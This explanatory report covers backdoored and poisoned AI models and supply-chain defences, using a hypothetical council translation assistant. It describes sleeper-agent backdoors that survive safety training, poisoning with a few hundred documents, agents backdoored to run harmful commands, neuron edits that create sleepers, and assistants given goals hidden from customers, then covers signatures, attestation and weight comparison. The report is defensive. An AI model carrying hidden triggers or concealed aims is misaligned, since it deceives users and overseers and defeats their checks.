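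None of this requires altered weights. Most of the projects send the service the same kind of request as its own app. The owner does bear a cost, but it comes from theft of a service, and the remedies are usage limits, account checks and narrower instructions. Inspecting the weights would waste money. Hijacking might still appeal to someone who wants a task that every provider refuses to perform, although that person can download an open model and run it privately instead.

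### Whether the owner gets the blame

The accountability argument is more convincing, but only in a revised form. Salem and colleagues imagine an attacker who turns a harmless image classifier into a tool for identifying faces in pornographic films. Si and colleagues imagine one who hijacks a public translation model to grade abusive text and then holds an open competition with it. In both cases, the public sees an unethical service running on the owner's model.

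The owner of a hijacked model can be blamed for its second task only if someone discovers that task. While the hijacking stays secret, a bystander sees only a German translation. An attacker who wants to embarrass the owner, such as a competitor, therefore has to reveal how to read the hidden answers. This lets the owner confirm the problem and withdraw the model, and it shows that at least one outsider knew the secret. Forging a document would be a quicker way to frame the owner.

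The risk also depends on the public holding the owner responsible. This was easier to believe in 2021, when a classifier had one job and a second one looked deliberate. People now expect a chatbot to do things its owner never planned. If the council's assistant writes a resident's homework, residents will mostly blame the instructions or the resident. But if it secretly sorted their letters by nationality, they would want an explanation from the council no matter who had arranged it, and they would find it hard to tell "our contractor's data was tampered with" from an excuse.

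It might also be an excuse. The owner in the original argument is an innocent victim, but Ghorbel and colleagues' camera operator is not. Neither are the companies considered in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), which give their own customer-facing assistants an aim the customer doesn't know about. The paper uses 15 models from five families to study whether an auditor who can only query an assistant can detect this. Such owners could escape the blame they deserve, because an owner who bought a clean model from a reputable vendor can invite anyone to inspect it.

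The accountability argument therefore reduces to a problem of evidence, which affects innocent and guilty owners alike. If residents' letters were found to have been reaching the council's fraud team, the model file would not show whether an intruder or a manager had diverted them, and the council itself holds many of the records that might.

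## Hidden behaviour that waits for a trigger

The hijacked translation model in Si and colleagues' experiment hid an answer in every translation, so anyone who knew the code could have found one in the first translation they checked. A function that activates only on a trigger is harder to find, because most replies contain no sign of it. The landlord function in the council's adapter partly works this way, since it affects only the 3 letters in 1,000 that mention the landlord, but a trigger can be far rarer than that.

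### The odds of meeting a rare trigger

Suppose that a share q of all inputs activates a hidden function, and a tester sends the model n inputs chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them activates the function is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If one input in ten million activates it and the tester tries 100,000, the chance is about 1%.

| Inputs that activate the function | Chance of meeting it in 1,000 random tests | Chance in 100,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
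|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 3 in 1,000, like the landlord's letters | 95% | Almost 100% | About 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 63% | About 300,000 |
| 1 in ten million | 0.01% | 1% | About 30 million |

When a trigger is as rare as the last one, passing the test is very weak evidence that there is no backdoor. If the council initially put the chance of such a backdoor in its assistant at 1%, 100,000 uneventful tests should lower its estimate only to 0.99%. Checking 30 million translations at one minute each would take a person 57 years without a break. Software can check replies much faster, but only if someone can specify what counts as a wrong reply.

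The real odds can be worse than the formula gives, because a backdoor may not respond every time its trigger appears. If it responds one time in five, the 1% falls to 0.2%. The test inputs also have to resemble those the model will receive in use. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, notes that a trigger can depend on the software around the model or on several turns of conversation. Testing a model in a chat window therefore can't establish how it will behave inside a different system.

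If a trigger appears by chance in one in ten million inputs, the council's assistant, at 1,000 letters a month, would receive it about once in 833 years, but an attacker who knows the trigger can send it at any time. A service with 100 million requests a day would receive the same trigger by chance about ten times daily, though the users might take the result for an ordinary mistake.

Hidden behaviour is hard to find by testing because it is absent nearly all the time. Testers can improve their odds by choosing inputs that someone might have a reason to target, such as letters about particular landlords, or by trying to reconstruct the trigger from the model itself.

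### Sleeper Agents

Developers routinely give models further training to make them safe. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this training also removes backdoors. They trained models to have backdoors, including one that wrote sound code in normal use and code with security holes when its trigger was present.

The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards it for answers that people prefer. In adversarial training, trainers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. The hidden behaviour could persist through all three, according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey that recounts the experiment.

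Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The trainers could correct only the bad behaviour they provoked, so a model could learn to behave well on their inputs and look safer while still responding to the real trigger.

Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, so their experiment measured how durable a backdoor can be but did not estimate how likely anyone is to plant one. They also had full control over the fine-tuning, which few attackers would have. An attacker who can only publish text on the web depends on a developer collecting enough of it to train on.

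### How many poisoned documents it takes

A poisoned document is one that someone has written or altered to change what a model learns. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. This would make large models harder to poison, because they train on more text. At 0.1%, an attacker would have to poison 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion.

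Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a backdoor's success depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training text. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents but did not work with 100.

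For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text, roughly one six-hundredth of what the 0.1% assumption would require. The 13-billion-weight models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

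They found the same pattern when they poisoned the fine-tuning data for existing models, including a Llama model with eight billion weights. This time the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. If this holds for translation, the council's contractor can't make a few hundred bad examples harmless by adding more good letters.

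The claim that 250 documents can corrupt any model goes further than the experiments behind it. In those experiments, the trigger only made the model produce gibberish, which is a nuisance and easy to notice. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. Their largest model was also much smaller than today's leading ones. Most importantly, they did not put the poisoned base models through realistic training to turn them into assistants, so they didn't show that the backdoor would reach a user.

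### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, then continued training the model on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had planted it, and they suggest that enough clean training may eventually remove some backdoors. This fits Meier and colleagues' finding that a brief round of clean fine-tuning largely stopped their altered models from leaking secrets.

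A more recent experiment, reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), had a worse result. The researchers trained models with up to four billion weights on partly poisoned text, then used clean data in three further stages of training to turn them into assistants that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make an assistant issue one particular harmful command.

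The researchers gave each finished assistant 32 tries at every test prompt and counted the prompts on which it issued the harmful command at least once. The largest model did so on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was something that occurs naturally in the victim's own requests, and on 10.5% when the attacker had to place the trigger somewhere the assistant would read it. The higher figure had been 92.0% after the first stage of clean training, so the last two stages hardly changed it.

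Those figures came from models trained on far more than 250 poisoned documents: about 500,000 short ones, or 0.1% of the training text. With 2,500, the smallest number tested, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run with the less effective kind of trigger. So nobody has shown that 250 documents can plant a harmful backdoor that survives to deployment. But filtering would have to be very good to prevent one, since a filter that caught 99% of the 500,000 documents would leave 5,000.

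It is also unclear how far these results apply to larger models. With the more effective trigger, Hu and colleagues' success rate rose from 13.1% at 600 million weights to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at four billion. They expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable, but could not afford to train one to check.

In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a range of fine-tuning attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended on the particular model and did not rise steadily with size. Some attacks that alter a model's weights had less effect on newer models than on older ones. Another kind of attack, reported in earlier work as nearly perfect on larger models, failed completely on models with one to four billion weights. Defences were no more dependable, and those designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely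 stopped attacks from another.

Later work has therefore qualified the conclusion of *Sleeper Agents*. Clean training removes some backdoors and leaves others almost untouched, and nobody can yet predict which from the outside. All these researchers could measure the effect because they knew the trigger, which the council doesn't. If the contractor gave the assistant clean training as a precaution, random tests would probably still find nothing unusual, whether or not the training had worked.

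### When the model can act

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs commands. The model itself only produces text. The software around it treats some of that text as instructions, carries them out with the permissions the user has granted, and returns the results to the model, which then chooses the next step. A bad answer from an ordinary chatbot does no harm until someone believes it, but an agent's software may act on a bad answer before anyone has read it.

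Suppose the council extends its assistant to also file each letter, set a priority for the repair and close cases that need no action. If the assistant only softens its translation of a complaint about a collapsing ceiling, a housing officer might still ask a question or look at the photographs. But if it also closes the case, no officer sees the letter, so nobody sends the inspector the family is waiting for.

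Coding agents, which write and run software, have unusually powerful tools. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft study published in November, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) examined attacks through the materials developers use to train these agents after the initial training on web text. They report that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to malicious activity, including remote code execution, in which an outsider runs a program of their choosing on someone else's machine.

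A backdoor can come from the supplier of the starting checkpoint or the supplier of the training data. A company could vet every example in its own training data and still inherit a backdoor from the checkpoint, or start with a clean checkpoint and buy a poisoned dataset. A coding agent's declared function also helps hide a backdoor, because one more command doesn't look strange from an agent whose job is to run commands.

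In Hu and colleagues' experiment, another AI model judged that 98.5% of the harmful commands produced with the more effective trigger would have worked as written. Each command would have run a program on the attacker's server, which the attacker could rewrite at any time without changing the model again. An inspector who found the program harmless could not rule out that it would later become harmful.

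Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned models with four billion weights averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. On a standard set of command-line tasks, the poisoned models never issued the harmful command. On tasks written to resemble the attack but without the trigger, they issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would produce about six harmful commands, so a large test on closely related tasks might have caught the problem.

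A hidden instruction can also be stored outside the model's weights. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, notes that an adapter, an add-on skill or an entry in an agent's memory can stay inactive until a particular prompt or stage of tool use. An agent's memory is text that the software saves and gives back to the model later. Like the doctored glossary for the council's translator, this text can change an unaltered model's behaviour for months.

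How much damage an agent can do depends on its permissions. Matsuoka observes that an agent without authority to change protected data cannot delete it by itself, and that a model on a machine cut off from the network cannot send secrets anywhere, even if someone has trained it to try. Even a model without a backdoor can do serious harm after a single malicious email if it has excessive permissions.

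### What it costs, and who has access

Making a backdoored model can be cheap. Antipov (2026) says in the Russian news report *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* that security specialist Katie Paxton-Fear put a hidden vulnerability into an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. That price doesn't include getting anyone else to use the altered copy, which could cost an outsider much more and the council's own contractor nothing.

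The most common objection to worrying about backdoors is that most attackers lack the access they need. The objection has some merit. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on the later stages of training assume access that ordinary web users don't have. An attacker who does alter a model must still get it into a system worth attacking, then either supply the trigger or rely on it to occur naturally. A stranger who wants to harm one particular council would almost certainly find it easier to send a deceptive email to a member of staff.

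But attackers don't all need the same access. Li and colleagues distinguish four kinds:

- adding examples to the training data, without touching the weights;
- reading and changing the weights directly;
- publishing an adapter for others to download; and
- uploading data to a commercial fine-tuning service, without seeing the model itself.

Anyone with an account can do the third, and any customer can do the fourth. Someone who can change the weights may not need to train anything. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning an agent into a sleeper by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model, although leading AI agents could spot the edits.

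Outsiders can even influence some of the initial training data. Reese and colleagues judge that poisoning web-scale training sets is feasible and increasingly practical. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, equivalent to about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used public collection of training text. That is more than the 0.1% in Hu and colleagues' strongest result, but the estimate does not show that the manipulated text would get through a developer's filters.

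Some of the later training data comes from the public too. Banerjee and Aarne point out that when developers keep training a model on its users' feedback, those users can influence it without access to the developers' systems. An attacker could gradually shift the model's behaviour by manipulating that feedback.

Many people have more direct access. Besides the developers, fine-tuners and makers of compressed copies, Matsuoka lists people who publish merged models, maintainers of agent extensions and anyone who breaks into a service that distributes these models or extensions. In the council's case, this means staff at several companies and some volunteers whose names it will never learn. A small risk per person can add up along a supply chain. To take invented numbers, if 200 people had sufficient access and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance that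 at least one would do so is about 2%.

The public record supports caution about the size of the threat. Matsuoka looked for a case in which a dormant implant led to coordinated destruction across many agents and found none in evidence up to 5 August 2026, though several of the individual steps had occurred. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, reports that nobody has spotted Microsoft's neuron-editing technique in use. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence here than it would be for most crimes, because a working backdoor produces few symptoms and the people it affects may never suspect the model.

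The access objection therefore gives the council good reason not to spend much on guarding against a distant attacker who would have to poison half a million web pages. It doesn't apply to the contractor's employees, because the council gave them access when it hired the contractor.

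## Proving where a model came from and that it is unchanged

The council can't keep the contractor's employees away from the adapter, because training it is their job, but it can find out which files they delivered and whether the assistant is still using them. Software engineers already have controls for this. These also work on models because a model, like a program, arrives as a set of files. The controls can establish whether two files are the same, who vouches for a file, how it was made, what went into it and whether a machine has loaded it, but they don't measure what the weights do.

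### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight by the smallest possible amount produces an entirely different hash. The chance that two different files share a hash by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, and the function is designed to stop anyone from making such a pair on purpose. The contractor can therefore check a 16-gigabyte model by comparing its 64-character hash with the expected one.

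A matching hash proves that the contractor has the same file as whoever published the hash. If the hub displays the hash beside the download, an intruder who controls the page can replace both, so the contractor should get the hash from another source, such as the developer's website.

A matching hash doesn't show whether someone changed the file before the hash was calculated. In their joint guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, New Zealand's NCSC and agencies from seven other countries say that hashes and signatures confirm that training data matches its source, but don't cover changes made before the data was published.

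### Signatures

A publisher can digitally sign a file's hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the private key was used to sign exactly this file. This proves that the publisher vouches for the file, as long as nobody else has used the private key.

A model is usually a folder of files, so it needs a signature that covers all of them. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for this from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The publisher lists every file with its hash and signs the list. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, one signature covers the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens). Changing any of them makes the signature check fail.

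Publishers can sign models with their own keys or through a service called Sigstore. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in through an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate and signs the file, and the service records the signature in a public log. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that the log shows who signed a file but not which website distributed it. This hardly matters to the council, because it can check a copy from any website against the same signature. The person checking must know whose signature to expect, because a valid signature alone proves only that somebody signed the file. The command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes the expected signer's identity as an input.

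NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. Signing is less established elsewhere. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) cites a 2023 study that found a low signing rate on Hugging Face. Sigstore's signing tool, *model-signing 1.1.1* (October 2025), is still labelled "alpha", meaning an early version.

Signature checking also lags behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that some producers sign their models, but that the people who deploy them still have to set up the check manually. If the contractor never checks the developer's signature, it does not protect the council.

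### Provenance attestations

An attestation is a signed statement of how someone produced a file or is running it. A provenance attestation for ordinary software records which system built a package, from which source code and with which settings. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework grades how far a user can rely on such records.

At Build Level 2 of the SLSA framework (2026), a hosted service builds the package and signs the build record, but a developer who can influence the process can still compromise the result. At Build Level 3, the service must also isolate each build from the others and keep its signing key out of reach, so the user trusts the service more and the individual developer less. Version 1.2 of the framework adds a Source Track, which records how a change got into the source code, including whether anyone reviewed it.

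Provenance is harder to establish for models, partly because people often run a different file from the one the developer signed. The council's contractor might use a compressed copy made by a stranger, which the developer's signature doesn't cover. The stranger can sign the copy, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) notes that such a signature is just as valid if the person who compressed the model also tampered with it. To confirm that the copy came from the original, someone has to repeat the compression and get the same file.

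Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a common format for compressed models. Two contained no weights in that format. None of the other 198 met the researchers' standard for independent checking, because none recorded the software environment that produced its files. GGUF has no field for this information. By comparison, the Linux distribution Debian can reproduce over 96% of its packages exactly.

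For four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not recreate any of the files at one common 4-bit setting from the published information alone. When they supplied two missing details, they recreated seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another. Changing a single setting in the compression software would remove the differences between the platforms they tested, but would raise one measure of prediction error by 0.06%. Publishers could therefore fix much of the problem by disclosing the missing details and changing that setting.

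If an inspector can't reproduce the model exactly, they can check whether the differences are small enough to be innocent, but this is a much weaker test. In Liu and Tsai's experiments, randomly placed tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights (16 million in a model with eight billion) could pass for ordinary variation, and a targeted change went undetected. If the original weights contain a backdoor, an honest compressor and an honest checker will both reproduce the same tampered model.

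The training also needs a record. In the prototype *AIBoMGen*, the training platform records the hashes and signs them, so the engineer who submits the job doesn't write the record. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes support for classification and regression on tables and images, which doesn't cover a translation adapter.

### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, data and software used to build an AI system. It is most useful when one of those components turns out to have a problem. If a developer announces that a base model contains a backdoor, for example, the council can search its lists for that model's name or hash instead of calling every contractor.

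The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security group OWASP. Both were created to list software components and have started to add fields for AI. The list is only a set of claims. A signature on it shows who made the claims and that nobody has changed them since, but a contractor can still leave something out.

Governments now largely agree on what such a list should contain. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements in seven groups, covering the list itself, the whole system, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure, security and performance. For each model, the elements include its producer, hash and lineage (the models it came from). They also distinguish the list's author from the model's producer, so a reader can tell whether an entry comes from the people who trained the model or from someone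 describing it afterwards.

The G7 elements are voluntary. The eight-country guidance advises organisations to require an AI bill of materials or equivalent documentation. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) updates the 2021 US list of minimum elements for all software, including AI software. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) adds that AI systems may need further elements.

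Public information for these lists is sparse. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an OWASP tool to generate lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average list scored 54.31 out of 100 for completeness. This average was inflated by required fields, such as the format version and serial number, for which every list got full marks. Fields on topics such as training data, limitations and safety averaged 19.51%. About 39% of the lists named a dataset, and only 211 contained a meaningful description of the model.

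Less popular models are probably documented less well. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that 7.1% declared their training datasets and 29.6% declared a base model. Some models with no declared base model were trained from scratch and have none to declare, but a council could not tell from the blank field whether a model was one of these.

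These studies measured what a tool can collect from public pages. A contractor knows much more about its own adapter, so the council can use the contract to demand a fuller list than it could generate on its own.

### Runtime attestation

Everything so far concerns files in storage, but the cloud company might store a correctly signed adapter and load a different one. One remedy is to check the signature each time the serving software starts. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* describes a Sigstore tool that does this, but only for services that an administrator has marked for checking. The tool protects the cloud company from a corrupted download, but the council is still exposed to the company itself, whose administrators control the tool.

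Runtime attestation gives administrators less control over the evidence. Some processors can run a program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment, where the hardware signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. In the council's case, the protected program would hash the base model, adapter and prompt as it loaded them, and the processor would sign those hashes together with a fresh random number from the council. The random number shows that the statement was not reused from an earlier check. The council would have to trust the chip's maker and the protected program, but not every administrator who can log in.

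The attestation covers only the machine that made it. If the cloud company routes some of the letters to another machine, the first machine's attestation will still be correct. The council therefore needs a connection that ends inside the protected program, so that an ordinary server can't answer in its place undetected. It also needs the expected hashes beforehand, because without them it can't tell whether the file identified in the attestation is the approved one.

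Similar hardware can provide evidence about earlier steps. Erfan and colleagues list research systems such as Atlas, which records a model's history using trusted execution environments, and AICert, which ties the finished model to its training settings and dataset hashes.

### Scanning for malicious code

A model file can also carry ordinary malware. Some formats can store program instructions alongside the weights, and loading such a file may run them. A malicious file could steal the contractor's passwords before the model is used to translate anything. Scanners look for such code, as antivirus software does.

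The eight-country guidance cites 2025 research that found people were still uploading malicious model files to popular platforms without the security checks flagging them. It also warns that attackers can hide pieces of malware among a model's weights, which antivirus software may not scan.

Changing the format is more dependable than scanning. A weight-only format such as safetensors stores labelled tables of numbers, with no instructions for the computer to execute. The guidance recommends such formats wherever possible because they rarely have significant drawbacks. Converting a file to safetensors takes a few minutes and removes the class of attacks that rely on executable code in the file.

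Malware scanning does not detect a backdoor in a model's weights. In its research on finding backdoors in open-weight models, Microsoft distinguishes tampering with a model's code, for which malware scanning is a first line of defence, from poisoning, which leaves the hidden behaviour in the weights. For example, an adapter that softens complaints about a landlord would pass any malware scan because it contains only ordinary numbers and no malicious code.

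### The council's assistant, link by link

Suppose the council requires all these controls. The contractor signs the adapter, the council signs the approved prompt, and the cloud company runs everything on attested hardware.

| What happens | What catches it | What the check depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the base model's file on the hub | The developer's hash or signature | The contractor checks it, and also verifies any compressed copy |
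| A cloud administrator replaces the adapter | The contractor's signature, or the hash in a runtime attestation | The signed list includes the adapter |
| An employee rewrites the system prompt | The hash of the approved prompt | The software includes the prompt in what it attests |
| The cloud company runs another model | Runtime attestation | The council knows the right hashes, and every letter goes to an attested machine |
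| The contractor alters the adapter, then signs it | None of these controls | |

The swapped base model is the easiest case. The contractor downloads the file, checks the developer's signature and rejects the file if the check fails. That signature doesn't cover compressed copies made by other people. Compressing the signed original is often simpler for the contractor than trying to reproduce someone else's compressed copy.

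Because the adapter is a separate file, the contractor has to sign it separately or list it together with the base model. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes a level of model signing that links a model's signature to those of the models it depends on. These links would let the council verify that this adapter belongs with this base model. If a cloud administrator uploaded a new adapter, the check would fail because the adapter would have no valid signature from the contractor.

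The altered prompt is the easiest to overlook, because the prompt may be stored outside the model's folder, such as in a settings page or a database. The council can hash the approved wording as easily as it can hash a model, but the software must then report the hash of the prompt it actually uses. A glossary or any other standing text that the assistant consults needs the same check.

Suppose that an engineer at the contractor trains the landlord function into the adapter before signing it. Every check still passes, even though all of them are working correctly. The hash matches because the council is comparing the altered file with itself. The signature is genuine because the contractor did produce the file. The provenance record correctly states that the contractor trained the adapter from the declared base model on a given day, and the bill of materials correctly lists the base model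 and a collection of council letters. Runtime attestation confirms that the altered adapter is the one translating the residents' mail.

This could be harder for the contractor if an independent platform trained the adapter and signed a record of the hashes of the data and the result. The adapter's hash would no longer match the record if an engineer altered it afterwards, and the data's hash would not match that of the council's own copy if an engineer altered the letters beforehand. But contractors have good reasons to change the letters, such as removing names and correcting bad translations, so the council would have to review and approve the final collection. It would then rely on its own reading of several thousand letters, in languages that few of its staff know. The base model could also already contain a backdoor.

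This is why Reese and colleagues recommend combining checks on a model's provenance with careful sourcing of data and monitoring for unusual behaviour.

### Valid attestations on malicious packages

The Miasma worm of June 2026 attacked ordinary software, but it shows the same problem on a much larger scale. The worm, malicious software that spreads by itself, got into packages that the software company Red Hat publishes on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code.

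According to Red Hat's incident report, *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), a malicious code editor extension compromised one GitHub account. On 29 May, an attacker used that account to put malicious code into the npm packages. Red Hat identified 32 affected packages. Together they had been downloaded about 80,000 times a week, according to Wiz's *Miasma* (2026). Installing any of them ran a program that stole passwords and access keys and tried to spread to other packages.

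Microsoft (2026) explains that the packages carried authentic provenance signatures because the attacker published them through Red Hat's legitimate publishing process. A customer who checked only for a valid attestation would have installed the worm with some confidence that the package was safe.

A similar attack had hit other npm packages three weeks earlier. It began with 84 malicious releases from one project and spread to more than 170 packages, some of them from the AI company Mistral. According to SLSA's analysis, the signatures on the packages' attestations were valid, but the service behind them met only Build Level 2, not Level 3 as some had reported. The isolation that Level 3 requires would have blocked the attackers' route.

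That defence is fair for the May attack but weaker for the June attack, Miasma. Wiz found that the Miasma attacker had used an employee's account to add code without the usual review. An isolated build service would build whatever code it received, and SLSA acknowledges that Level 3 does not ensure that the source code was written with good intent. A rule accepting only changes with Source Track evidence of review would have addressed Miasma more directly.

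The council has a harder problem than Red Hat's customers. When Red Hat noticed an intruder, it revoked the stolen access, removed the packages and told everyone. A contractor that deliberately alters an adapter uses its own account and key, so it has no theft to report. If the contractor also reviews its own changes, requiring review only adds a second signature from the same firm.

### What a valid signature is still good for

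Signatures are still useful despite Miasma. They stop people without the signing key from passing off a file as the key holder's, and most of the people who can interfere with the council's model don't have the contractor's key. According to SLSA, even Level 2 protects well against impostor packages, because an attacker can't produce provenance from a source repository they don't control.

Signatures also narrow the list of suspects. If the council finds the landlord function in an adapter with the contractor's valid signature, nobody at the hub or the cloud company can have added it after the contractor signed. Either someone at the contractor added it, someone used the contractor's key, or the function was already in the data or the base model when the contractor started. That is still a long list, but without a signature the contractor could also blame every administrator who later had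 access to the file. A contractor who knows this in advance may be less willing to add such a function for a landlord.

A signature can narrow the list of suspects only if the signing key belongs to an identifiable person. If a dozen engineers share one key, the signature identifies only their company. A service like Sigstore also records the time and account in a public log, and an investigator can compare these with staff records. However, Red Hat's case shows that the account's owner may also be a victim.

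Records also make the clean-up faster. Red Hat used its build and dependency records to establish that none of its product builds contained the malicious versions, and closed the incident on 17 June, less than three weeks after the attack began. Google (2025) expects that signed records readable by both people and software could automate a significant part of the response to such incidents in machine learning. A national health service with several hundred assistants might need this automation more than a council with one.

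Finally, a signed file gives investigators a fixed point for later comparison. Wiz reported that the malicious packages did not match their supposed source code, and the mismatch was visible even though the attestations were valid. A model has no source code to check it against, but an investigator can compare its weights with those of its base, or this year's adapter with last year's. This requires the files themselves, because a hash shows only that something changed. The council should therefore keep its own copy of every adapter and prompt it has approved, along with the signatures. Ten years of adapters would fit on a cheap memory stick.

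## Comparing a model's weights with its base

If the contractor trained the landlord function into the adapter, the function is in the file even when no letter mentions the landlord. A tester who doesn't know the trigger may never see the function operate, but anyone with the file can examine every number in it. Weight comparison means examining the difference between a model's weights and those of its declared base model. The council can arrange this if it kept a copy of the approved adapter and knows which base model the contractor used.

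### What the subtraction leaves

For each table of weights, the examiner computes

ΔW = W(delivered model) − W(base model)

If a weight was 0.120 in the base model and is 0.123 in the delivered one, the difference is 0.003. The examiner doesn't need to subtract if the change comes as a separate adapter, because multiplying the adapter's two thin tables together gives exactly this difference. If the contractor has merged the adapter into the base model, the examiner has to subtract. Compression makes the comparison less clear because rounding shifts nearly every weight a little, so it is best to compare the version from before compression.

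Subtraction also removes whatever the two files have in common. If someone planted a backdoor in the base model before the contractor downloaded it, the backdoor's weights are in both files and cancel out. At best, the comparison can show that the people who worked on the model afterwards didn't add a backdoor.

A legitimate fine-tune also changes many weights, so the examiner needs to know what an ordinary fine-tune of the same base model looks like. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how strongly a fine-tune's weight changes act on each token in the vocabulary and ranked the tokens by the result. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base model produced rankings with a correlation of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. The measurement mostly reflected the base model rather than what either fine-tune had learned.

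Khilar's remedy was to measure several clean fine-tunes of the same base model (five were enough) and ask how unusual the suspect is beside them:

z = (suspect's score − average clean score) ÷ spread of the clean scores

In an invented example, the token "the" scores 9.0 in the council's adapter, against a clean average of 8.8 and a spread of 0.4, which gives it an unremarkable z of 0.5. The landlord's name scores only 4.5, but its clean average is 2.0 and its spread is 0.5, so its z is 5. Ranking by z instead of raw score therefore moves the landlord's name ahead of "the".

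To get clean fine-tunes, the council could pay a second firm to train a few adapters on the same approved letters, but this would cost more than most councils spend on checking a translator. It would also fail if the fault was in the letters, because every adapter would learn to soften the same complaints and the softening would look normal.

### Lazarus, from the defender's side

Comparing a model's weights with its base is most useful for detecting small, deliberate edits. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Lazarus, a Microsoft technique that makes such edits to individual neurons. Altering seven neurons in a model with eight billion weights made it produce the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions that contained the trigger, and in none of those that didn't. These figures measure what the model would have written next in a recorded session,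 so an agent working freely might behave differently.

Ordinary testing showed little sign of the edit. An edited model with 27 billion weights completed 37 of 88 command-line tasks, compared with 41 for the original. Each model had one attempt per task, so a gap of four could easily be luck. A deployer who had never seen the original's score would also have nothing to compare the edited model's score with.

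Zeng and colleagues then tried to find the edits without the original weights. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 one model at a time, with up to two hours to inspect its weights and run it. The set contained 114 edited models and 103 clean public ones.

| AI auditor | Edited models called tampered | Clean models called tampered | Clean models called clean |
|---|---|---|---|
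| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 | 1 of 103 | 0 of 103 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 | 2 of 103 | 96 of 103 |

AI agents can therefore detect many of these edits with few false alarms. But Astra never declared a model clean, so its users would get either an alarm or no verdict. Opus did, but it wrongly declared 47 edited models clean.

The researchers also turned the auditors' clues into an automatic detector. It measures, for example, whether a neuron's weights are unusually large or small compared with its neighbours', and combines this with signs that follow from how the edit works. On models held back for testing, it caught 32 of 35 edited ones (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). All the edited models were made from the same three originals with the same technique, so the detector may do worse on other edits.

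Edits are much easier to find when the original weights are available. If the model has had no other training, subtracting the original weights leaves zeros everywhere except at the edited neurons, which a few lines of code can find. An edit inside a legitimate fine-tune is harder to see, but fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while the edit described by Zeng and colleagues changes a few groups of weights by a lot. They therefore advise hubs and vendors to compare every model with its declared base.

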